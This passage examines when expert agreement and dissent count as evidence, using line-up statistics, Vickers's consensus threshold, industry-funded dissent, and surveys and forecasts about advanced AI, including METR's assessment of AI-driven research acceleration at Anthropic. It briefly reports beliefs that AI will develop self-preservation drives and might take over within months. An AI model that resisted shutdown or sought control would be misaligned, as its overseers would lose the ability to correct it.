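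The argument works if experts who share a justified belief are more likely to disagree about other theories than experts who share an unjustified one. Dellsén thinks they are, because a field that agrees on an unjustified theory probably reaches agreement too easily. Suppose critical fields disagree about a neighbouring question 80% of the time and conformist fields 20%. If a layperson thinks a field is equally likely to be critical or conformist, learning that its experts disagree about that question raises the probability that it is critical from 50% to 80%.

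Disagreement also suggests that the experts use different assumptions or standards of evidence. If they all accept a theory anyway, its support probably does not depend on any one of those assumptions.

Dellsén argues that rational people can disagree if they have different evidence or background beliefs, so disagreement doesn't show that some of the experts are irrational. Even if some are, the rational ones also accept the theory on which everyone agrees.

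The argument applies only to factual questions within one field. Physicists' disagreements about God are no reason to trust their agreement about electrons. The argument also does little to rule out pressure aimed at a single claim. Soviet biologists could have argued freely about questions on which the party had no position and still have endorsed Lysenko out of fear. Dellsén replies that an explanation that posits a special reason to conform on one theory is more complicated, and so less plausible. That reply is fair when nobody has seen any sign of pressure, but Lysenko had announced the pressure on biologists in 1948.

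### When unanimity is too good to be true

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show that unanimous witnesses can become less convincing as their number grows. They consider a police line-up of six people, including one suspect. Before any witness is heard, the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. In a fair line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13.3% of the time. But 1% of line-ups are faulty, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description. In those, every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

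If n witnesses all pick the suspect, the probability of guilt is:

(0.99 × 0.52^n + 0.01 × 0.9^n) / (0.99 × 0.52^n + 0.99 × 0.133^n + 0.02 × 0.9^n)

| Unanimous witnesses | Probability of guilt if no line-up is ever faulty | Probability of guilt if 1% are faulty | Probability that this line-up was faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 78.8% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 91.5% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 93.8% | 9.3% |
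| 4 | 99.6% | 92.0% | 15.3% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88.0% | 23.9% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 58.5% | 83.0% |

The probability of guilt peaks when three witnesses agree and never reaches 95%. Ten witnesses would almost never all pick the same person in a fair line-up, even if that person were guilty, so their unanimity is mostly evidence that the line-up was faulty. If only one line-up in 10,000 is faulty, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten are still less convincing than three.

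Dissent strengthens the evidence here for the same reason as in Dellsén's example. The probability of guilt is about 82% if nine of the ten witnesses pick the suspect, and about 97% if eight do.

Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule in the Talmud that the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, should acquit a defendant whom its judges unanimously found guilty. The statistician Andrew Gelman objects in *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince* that the paper contains no data on real line-ups and that its conclusion probably depends on an assumption of independence. The rates for fair line-ups do come from an experiment, but Gunn and colleagues assumed the 1% and the 90%. The fall towards 50% also requires faulty line-ups to be completely uninformative. If witnesses in them were even slightly more likely to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one, enough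 unanimous witnesses would make guilt nearly certain.

The model therefore doesn't reliably show how many witnesses are too many, but it does give good reason to distrust very large likelihood ratios. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of a fault that made all 500 of Montañez and colleagues' unanimous witnesses affirm the claim would lower the claim's probability from 93% to about 9%.

### Vickers's 95% threshold

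The philosopher Peter Vickers is much more willing to trust near-unanimity. In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), he argues that a claim will last as long as science does if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it a scientific fact and their community is large, international and diverse. He says no claim meeting these criteria has ever been overturned.

Groupthink could also produce 95% agreement. In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, Vickers answers this worry with cases in which scientists agreed on something before they could observe it. Geologists agreed that continents move before instruments could track the movement, and chemists agreed that the benzene molecule is a ring before microscopes could show it. Later observations confirmed the consensus in both cases.

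Alai notes in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science* that Vickers relies on the record of 95% agreement so far, without fully explaining why it should be so reliable. Vickers lists 30 claims or bodies of knowledge that met the threshold long ago. If one in twenty such claims were false, 30 chosen at random would still all be true about a fifth of the time, so the list alone cannot show that the threshold is infallible. Defenders of the threshold could also explain away a failure by deciding afterwards that the community had not been diverse enough.

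The threshold is also hard to apply. Vickers's own team asked scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether a virus causes COVID-19. According to Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus*, 6,807 replied and 93.2% agreed. Agreement was below the 95% threshold even though the claim is about as secure as any in medicine, probably because the survey included physicists and others with no special knowledge of viruses, whereas the threshold concerns relevant scientists. Alai adds that the threshold is meant to be sufficient but not necessary, so a claim that falls short of it may still be true.

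Vickers and Dellsén disagree less than they seem to. Most of Vickers's examples, such as that the Sun is a star, are claims that experts could hardly get wrong, and Dellsén exempts such claims. Unanimity in the line-up is suspicious because it may come from a common fault, and requiring a large and diverse community makes such a fault less likely. Dellsén's argument is more useful for newer or more speculative theories, where we should expect some experts to make mistakes.

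### Dissent that someone paid for

Dissenters are evidence of independent judgment among experts only if they reached their own views independently. From the mid-1950s to the mid-2000s, tobacco companies paid for much of the research and advocacy that denied the harms of smoking. Dellsén thinks that promoting dissenters in this way should make a consensus *more* credible to laypeople. He is right if a company merely publicizes scientists who already disagree, because their dissent is real, even though the publicity makes it look more common than it is.

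But it's wrong if the company creates the dissent. In the example with 100 experts, suppose a company paid all five dissenters, who would otherwise have accepted the theory. The experts' own judgements would then be unanimous, so the likelihood ratio would be 2.9 rather than 900. The layperson would need some other sign of independence, such as disagreement about neighbouring theories.

Philosophers have tried to define the kind of dissent that harms science. Biddle and Leuschner, in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (2015), distinguish dissent that helps research from dissent that impedes it. They give four conditions that together mark dissent as harmful:

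- Wrongly rejecting the claim would have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates conventional standards.
- It protects producers from risk at the public's expense.
- The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

The tobacco case meets all four conditions. But Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or that childhood vaccines are safe, act against the interests of drug companies, so the conditions miss some harmful dissent.

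Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, proposes that dissent is inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, distributes the risks of error unjustly, or uses unworkable standards of evidence. Miller defends the first two conditions by arguing that value judgements shape scientific claims, so flawed values produce flawed claims. These conditions may help a government decide which research to act on, but a layperson who wants to know whether smoking causes cancer learns little from hearing that an error would hurt smokers more than tobacco shareholders.

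The condition about evidence is much more useful for that purpose. Miller describes an industry researcher who fed ladybirds maize genetically modified to contain a toxin against rootworms. After eight days, nearly all the ladybirds had died. In a later experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the maize was safe for ladybirds. That experiment would probably have found the maize safe whether or not it was, so its result is not evidence of safety.

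The same question can separate the two kinds of dissent. Would this person have dissented even if the evidence for the consensus were overwhelming? Knowing the person's motives isn't enough to answer this, because a company may pay for a sound study and a scientist with no financial stake may be stubborn. Le Bihan and Amadi argue in *On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent* (2016) that hidden agendas are neither necessary nor sufficient for harmful dissent. In their view, the harm depends on skewed research that reaches the public effectively.

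A layperson who cannot assess the research can still consider who the dissenters are and how they argue. Their dissent deserves more weight if they work in several countries, have different funders and raise similar objections, as Holmes and du Toit did about continental drift. It deserves less if most of them depend on one industry, or if they repeat an objection in advertisements and interviews without answering other researchers' replies. Dissenters who held their view before anyone paid them are also more likely to be sincere.

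The layperson will often remain unsure, and real dissent may still have some value as evidence. Suppose the layperson in the example with 100 experts had thought it equally likely that a company would pay five experts to dissent and that nobody would pay any. A split of 95 to 5 would then have a likelihood ratio of about 60, which is far below 900 but still makes the split much stronger evidence than unanimity.

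## How opinions about advanced AI are formed

Experts who fear advanced AI and experts who dismiss that fear often accuse each other of bias. Both accusations may be partly right, because opinions on each side depend on who joins a field, which arguments its members hear, whom they trust and what they stand to gain. A layperson who gives less weight to one side's agreement for these reasons should check whether they also apply to the other side.

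### Who joins the field

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leading figures in work on extinction and similar risks, answered a survey. The 59 who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median probability of 25% that humanity will become extinct or permanently disempowered before 2100, from any cause. Estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. The median attendee also gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

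The lowest estimate at the Summit equals the median that AI Impacts found among AI researchers for a similar outcome. The two questions differ, but we should expect a large gap between the groups because people who think a risk is tiny rarely make a career of reducing it.

Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments, and 800 of them conclude that the risk is 1% while 200 conclude that it is 30%. If 2% of the first group and 40% of the second go to work on the problem, the field gains 16 people who say 1% and 80 who say 30%. Its median estimate is 30%, although most people who studied the arguments thought the risk was 1%. If the arguments had persuaded only 50 of the 1,000, the field would gain 19 people who say 1% and 20 who say 30%, and its median would still be 30%. The median is therefore very weak evidence of how persuasive the arguments are. The share of people who end up worried after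 studying the arguments would be more useful, but measuring it would require following a group who had not chosen the subject themselves.

Attendees' answers are more informative on questions that did not affect who came. Of the 59, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, but on average attendees leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing AI itself from taking over. A group selected for fearing rogue AI would be unlikely to give that second answer. One critic objected that the organisers had recommended essays by prominent figures that promoted work on preventing human power grabs, so the answers may have reflected what attendees had just read. An organiser replied that attendees' own votes soon decided which essays got attention, and that many people had probably answered before reading them.

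Selection also affects people who build AI. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible has little reason to join a company trying to build it, and someone who expects it to end in disaster may refuse to. Those who remain will mostly think AGI is achievable and manageable, whether or not they are right. Researchers who consider talk of extinction a distraction from AI's present harms tend to work in other fields, such as AI ethics, where they are unlikely to be invited to the Summit. A survey of any of these groups would therefore have a fairly predictable result.

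### Familiarity with the arguments

Experts who aren't worried about advanced AI may not have heard the case for worrying. To find out, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed people by email. Field contacted 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 111 who replied (about 10%), two thirds were academics and about a tenth were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that Field also attended.

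Many respondents did not know basic concepts from AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) Even so, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people generally overstate those risks.

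Respondents who knew the concepts tended to be less dismissive. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the opinion that catastrophic risks are overstated. This correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, although Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong.

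Learning the concepts may make people worry, but worried people may also be more likely to look the concepts up. Working in AI safety could also explain both the familiarity and the worry. The safety researchers knew the vocabulary better than anyone else and were much less likely to call the risks overstated. Suppose they made up a twelfth of respondents and rated their familiarity 2.5 points higher than the rest on a five-point scale, with a typical spread of answers in each group. That difference alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity had no effect on opinion within either group.

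The same kind of evidence can also support the opposite conclusion. Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly specialised statistical technique, were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about (correlation 0.28). A sceptic could infer that people worry about AI because they don't understand machine learning, with no more justification than someone who claims that people dismiss the risk because they don't understand AI safety.

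Field also ran an experiment, which is a better way to investigate causes. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned afterwards, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people were left at that stage, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only a few minutes' reading, which is very different from months of study.

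About half of Field's respondents thought that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation, so many of them accepted a central part of instrumental convergence without knowing its name. A layperson therefore shouldn't dismiss a sceptic for not knowing a term. It is better to ask whether the sceptic has an answer to the argument behind it.

### Company researchers and academics

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many said it would make every other danger from AI arrive sooner, and that laws and institutions would fall behind.

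These interviews do not show that 80% of AI researchers share that concern. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, mainly because they had published on subjects such as self-improving AI, had presented at relevant workshops or knew someone involved. A researcher who considered the subject silly was less likely to be invited and less likely to accept. The team looked for people with contrary views and does not claim a consensus. The interviews are more useful as evidence of why researchers disagree.

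Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. The company researchers said they discussed the subject regularly at work and their leaders encouraged it. One participant said anyone who raised it in universities risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

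Company researchers may know more than university researchers. One described watching argument after argument about the limits of AI turn out to be false. But selection could produce the same divide between the two groups even if neither knew more. Suppose that half of 100 university researchers think AI will soon automate research, and that 60% of these believers and 10% of the sceptics leave for AI companies. Believers will then make up 86% of the company researchers and 31% of those who stay. Participants at the companies said that "deep believers" do often move there from universities.

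Researchers who have left AI companies could help distinguish between these explanations. They still know much of what they learned there, but have less reason to please the company. If they remain as confident as current employees, inside knowledge probably explains much of that confidence. Field and colleagues interviewed four former employees and found mixed views, but four is far too few to settle the matter. People who leave may also have been less convinced in the first place.

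### Repeating a few sources

Most work on reducing existential risk now assumes that AGI will arrive in less than ten years. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) calls this "consensus" "somewhat overconfident, and also somewhat unreal". He thinks many people who say AGI is close believe it mainly because a few prominent people do, but give technical arguments when asked why. Listeners then think they have heard many separate judgements.

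When people asked Benson-Tilsen in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, he explained how it might help to control AI. He admits that his main reason was that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential early writer on the dangers of AI, was working on it. Benson-Tilsen thinks that following Yudkowsky led people to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, he adds that deference can create a false impression that a question is settled. He accepts that everyone has to defer on most questions, and asks people to say when they do.

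Some readers objected that people normally and properly change their minds because of other people's arguments. Someone who checks another person's argument and accepts it has added a judgement of their own. Benson-Tilsen replies that many people who expect AGI soon have not done this checking, since they cannot discuss examples or say what remains uncertain. If accurate, this would be good evidence of deference, but it rests on his impressions from conversations.

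The computer engineer Wei Dai raises a different objection, that someone planning a career in AI risk could learn enough to judge its central questions without deferring. Dai thinks Yudkowsky's strategy had mistakes that others could have noticed at the time, so the problem was partly a poor choice of whom to follow. Benson-Tilsen still considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, but thinks deferring to him went badly anyway. The dispute matters less to a layperson than to Dai and Benson-Tilsen, because followers add little evidence whether their guru is good or bad.

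Researchers do not seem to have surveyed people who work on AI about whom they defer to, but the Summit survey provides a hint. Half of the attendees' median dates for AGI fell between 2031 and 2036, a narrow range, while half of their risk estimates fell between 14% and 50%. If attendees had copied the same few people on both questions, their risk estimates should have been closer together, unless those few people disagreed about the risk. The narrow range of dates could still come from deference, shared evidence or who receives an invitation. Researchers could learn more by asking each person which sources most influenced their date and what evidence would change it.

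Experts who aren't worried about advanced AI also defer to others. One doctoral student whom Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that most AI researchers even think about AI automating their work. Someone who dismisses an idea without examining it, because colleagues dismiss it, is deferring to them, so a thousand such dismissals may reflect very few independent judgements.

### Money, status and inside information

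Employees of AI companies often own shares that become more valuable when investors expect rapid progress, which gives them a reason to exaggerate how capable AI will be. Several of the researchers interviewed in 2025 thought that AI companies do exaggerate. But employees can also see unreleased models and internal measurements, so outsiders have to weigh employees' better information against their stronger motive to exaggerate.

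Testimony is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest, because that interest cannot explain it. Suppose that progress at a company is either fast or slow. An employee with shares would report fast progress 90% of the time if it is fast and 60% of the time if it is slow, so a report of fast progress has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favour of fast progress. The same employee would report slow progress 10% of the time if it is fast and 40% of the time if it is slow, so a report of slow progress has a ratio of 4 in favour of slow progress.

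It is hard to tell which way a company's interests bias its claims. A company that wants to impress investors may exaggerate its speed, but one that wants to avoid regulation, or to keep its methods from competitors, may understate it. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. There it put its central estimate just below 2 and called this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

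The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but "less than two" sounds more reassuring. Anthropic also had a reason to want a low figure, because its safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

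Warnings about danger are ambiguous in the same way. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, which could reduce his company's revenue. But a slowdown that binds every company might also protect those already ahead, and a warning that AI is dangerously powerful can work as advertising. Actions that put a person's own money at risk are easier to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to give up his right to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. His refusal is excellent evidence that he was sincere, but he could still have been wrong.

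Sceptics have interests as well. Yann LeCun, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at practically zero, founded a company that is developing alternatives to language models, so he benefits if investors think language models are a dead end. An academic may gain status by doubting what AI companies claim. One professor told Field and colleagues that scepticism is part of academic culture, but also that he saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. His second statement deserves extra weight because it goes against the culture around him. For the same reason, so does a company researcher's opinion that AI's effect on research will be gradual rather than explosive.

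Company leaders' recent forecasts have been more accurate than their financial interests might suggest. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had expected much too little progress, AI experts somewhat too little, and company leaders slightly too much. What the leaders predicted would happen within six months generally took between six and 18 months. This is some evidence that they had useful information. But people who always predict rapid progress will also look well informed whenever progress is rapid, and 18 months is too short to tell which explanation is right.

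Inside information is also unreliable when it consists of employees' impressions. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying, in an earlier risk report, on a survey of its staff. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and possibly leading, and people have difficulty judging how much AI helps them.

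### The shift of November 2026

Within about two weeks in November 2026, several well-known forecasters said they expected very advanced AI sooner than they had before. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts the most. Its members forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now thought it likely in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

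Others also moved their predictions earlier. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported on 19 November that Sentinel, a forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thought AI might take over within six to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

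Most of the change in these four forecasters' views traces back to one document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A layperson who treated the four changes as independent would therefore count much of the same evidence more than once. Lifland and colleagues call the assessment the biggest influence on their new forecasts, and Mowshowitz presents Christiano's and Patel's predictions as part of the response to it. Sentinel's change is separate evidence only to the extent that its forecasters relied on something else.

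*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the test scores, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

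If the assessment has a likelihood ratio of 3 for the claim that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive by the end of 2027, someone who thought the claim 20% likely should raise their estimate to 43%. Treating the four forecasters as independent, with a ratio of 3 each, would raise it to 95%. But the forecasters all read the same evidence, like ten doctors reading one scan, so their reactions cannot support the claim more strongly than that evidence does.

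Their reactions are still useful to a layperson who cannot tell how strong that evidence is. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, so the finding should have changed their views a lot if they trusted it.

They also extrapolated from the new figures in several ways and got dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. One method extends the recent pace of progress, another extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does, and a third extends workers' own reports of how much AI helps them. These methods are not fully independent, because several of them will be wrong together if Anthropic is unusual or its figures are misleading.

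| Evidence | Origin of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment, November | Anthropic's internal data and staff | Progress about 2 times as fast |
| Code figures analysed by Kwa (2026), July | Anthropic's published figures | Each researcher's output more than doubled |
| Informal staff polls, October | Anthropic employees | Own work up to 12 times as fast |
| Survey of researchers | OpenAI employees | Own work about 1.3 times as fast, by one calculation |
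| Research-automation results in a safety report | Google DeepMind | Closer to OpenAI's results than to Anthropic's, by one account |
| Public test scores analysed by Epoch AI, April | Many companies' models | Acceleration on three of four measures |

The first three rows all depend on Anthropic, and the fourth and fifth come from its competitors. The rows also measure different things. Researchers can work much faster while progress speeds up only a little if they still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Epoch AI's result is the most independent of Anthropic. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the result is not evidence that AI was speeding up research.

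Although Anthropic was the common source, METR could have reported no acceleration, and it publicly disagreed with the company about the early-warning threshold. Its conclusion is therefore worth more than Anthropic's word alone. How much more depends on how far someone already trusted the company. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's finding fits what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying, and he later wrote that people should have shortened their forecasts months earlier. That criticism is fair for anyone who believed the companies, but people who suspected them of exaggerating had good reason to wait for an outsider to look. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

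The economist Karthik Tadepalli publicly endorsed METR's findings but later became less convinced. Tadepalli argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the main cause of the speedup, but did not rule out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive would naturally let them run more experiments. If AI's direct help and the extra computing power for experiments contributed equally to a doubling of speed, AI's direct help would account for a factor of about 1.4 instead of 1.7.

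Tadepalli also doubts the staff polls. A standard economic model implies that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep using the best models instead of an older one. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. People probably think more carefully about a concrete sacrifice than about a multiple in a poll, so the lower figure seems more credible, although differences between the two companies may also explain some of the gap.

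Tadepalli finds people's reactions suspiciously one-sided. Forecasters who move their dates earlier when METR finds a speed-up should have moved them later if it had found none. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions. It pushed them back after publishing *AI 2027*, then its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's measurements have also disappointed people who relied on them. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) used them to conclude that progress that year had been only somewhat faster than usual, although there had been good arguments for expecting it to be very fast.

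Google DeepMind's results are a more direct test of whether forecasters weigh evidence on both sides. Tadepalli thinks the research-automation results in the company's safety report on Gemini 4 look more like OpenAI's than like the acceleration METR described at Anthropic. He had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead because their internal models were better, but Google DeepMind's new models have since caught up on public tests. If AI's help with research mattered most, a company with weaker internal models should have struggled to catch up. Google DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, as Tadepalli concedes, and Anthropic may have found better ways of using AI. But anyone who generalises from Anthropic to the whole industry should also count Google DeepMind, and its results should partly reverse the shift in forecasts.

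Google DeepMind's interests do not clearly favour either answer. A company trying to impress investors has little reason to understate how much AI speeds up its research, but one reporting on safety may prefer a reassuring result.

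## What structured discussion among experts achieves

The forecasters who read METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 might have understood it better if they had first discussed it with one another, but their opinions would then have been even less independent. In any discussion among experts, each may learn more, but an outsider then has less reason to count their opinions separately.

How much discussion helps depends largely on what the experts share. In the urn game, people would have done much better if they had shown one another the balls they had drawn instead of only announcing their guesses. Real discussions mix evidence with bare opinion, so experiments are needed to find out whether they help.

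### Experiments on sharing estimates

For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate six facts, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in groups of 12, answered each question five times and earned money for coming close to the truth. Between rounds they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's estimates on another two, and nothing on the last two.

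When students saw other people's answers, their own answers moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The correct answer also tended to fall nearer the edge of the group's range.

A simple identity explains how this can happen. For any set of estimates:

(average − truth)² = average of (estimate − truth)² − average of (estimate − average)²

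The left-hand side is the group's squared error. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the individuals, and the second measures how spread out their estimates are. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people say 60, 90 and 120. Their average is 90, and the identity gives 100 = 700 − 600. After seeing each other's answers, they say 85, 90 and 95. The average is still 90, and the identity becomes 100 = 117 − 17, after rounding.

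Although the three individuals have become much more accurate, the group has not improved at all. An outsider is arguably worse off, because the second set of answers, unlike the first, seems to rule out the truth.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) got a more encouraging result in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities in pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar, and to revise their answers twice. In some groups of 40, each person saw the average answer of four others. In other groups of 40, one person was at the centre and the other 39 saw only that person's answer. A control group revised alone.

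The average became more accurate in 12 of the 13 evenly connected groups, and its error fell by about a tenth overall. The control groups barely changed. People whose first estimates were good tended to revise them less, so the others' estimates moved towards theirs. In the centralised groups, the error fell by about 43% when the central person's estimate lay on the same side of the average as the truth, and rose by about 20% when it did not.

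How the groups were connected cannot explain why the two experiments differ, because the Zurich students were evenly connected too. Becker (2018) argues in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a modest improvement. The students' combined estimate did improve slightly, mostly when they saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to a quirk of their questions, on which most students guessed too low and a few guessed far too high. The high guesses pulled up the average that everyone saw.

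A larger experiment makes the improvement look less dependable. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) put 4,000 people into 200 groups of 20. Half of the groups exchanged only numbers, and half talked in a chatroom for three minutes. The average estimate became more accurate in 45% of the groups that exchanged numbers and 54% of those that talked, and neither figure differs clearly from chance.

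When most first estimates lay on the same side of the average as the truth, 69% of the chatroom groups improved after talking, compared with 40% otherwise. Groups also tended to improve when their most talkative member started on that side, but talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones.

Giving one person extra influence can still be useful when a few wild guesses distort the average. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) found this by reanalysing four earlier experiments. When the students guessed how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006, their average first guess was 838 and the correct answer was 198, so a group that followed one member picked at random would often have done better. But their median guess was 170, so taking the median removes the problem without giving anyone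 extra influence.

These participants were mostly strangers with a few minutes to guess at trivia. Experts who explain their evidence to one another may gain much more, as Iris and Jill did by ruling out alternatives together. Still, in the first two experiments people's opinions reliably moved closer together, while their accuracy improved only slightly at best. Agreement within a group *after* its members have compared opinions is therefore a poor guide to the group's accuracy.

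### Delphi panels and consensus conferences

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of discussion without letting a talkative person dominate. Experts answer a questionnaire privately. An organiser sends back a summary of the group's answers, sometimes with the reasons people gave, and the experts answer again. After a few rounds, the organiser reports the median or mean answer.

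*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) suggests that anonymity may reduce social pressure, and cites a 2005 study in which feedback improved accuracy, whether as statistics or arguments. But experts can still see the majority view even when they don't know who holds it. The Zurich experiment was in effect a Delphi panel whose members exchanged no reasons, and they still converged.

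Many organisers continue the rounds until a fixed share of the panel agrees, such as 75%. Agreement is then partly a product of the stopping rule, so the panel's consensus alone is weak evidence for the claim. A layperson should look for the first-round answers, which the experts gave independently. If most of them already agreed, the consensus is much better evidence than if they disagreed widely at first and converged later.

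Medical consensus conferences bring people together in person. The US National Institutes of Health ran the best-known ones from 1977 to 2013. A panel of about a dozen people, chosen because they had not taken sides on the question, listened to specialists present the evidence in public. The panel then wrote a statement, often working late into the night, and read it out on the third day.

Miriam Solomon, who has studied these conferences, objects that they usually came too late to settle anything. In February 1994, the conference panel on stomach ulcers recommended antibiotics, which several trials had already shown to stop ulcers from returning. In Solomon's view, the conferences mainly helped spread conclusions that researchers had already reached. This was useful, since many doctors were still prescribing only antacids, but it means that the panel's agreement added little to the evidence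 from the trials.

A panel of neutral reviewers can provide some check on specialists, who might all share a bias, but the check is weak when the panel spends two days hearing presentations by those same specialists. The panel also has to produce a statement by the third morning, so it will produce one whether or not its members agree.

John Beatty worries that a joint statement can hide disagreement from the people who most need to know about it, and he illustrates this with the geneticists' radiation report of 1956. He and the political theorist Alfred Moore later proposed that a group should agree on what to let stand as its position while openly reporting that a minority disagrees. Outsiders would then also learn that the dissenters had taken part, had lost the argument inside the group and still accepted the procedure as fair.

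### Forecasters with a reason to persuade one another

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 participants made forecasts alone and in teams from June to October. To encourage productive discussion, the organizers offered prizes for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in 2022, so for questions that resolve after 2030, the organisers asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded them for getting that right. Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median forecasts for AI.

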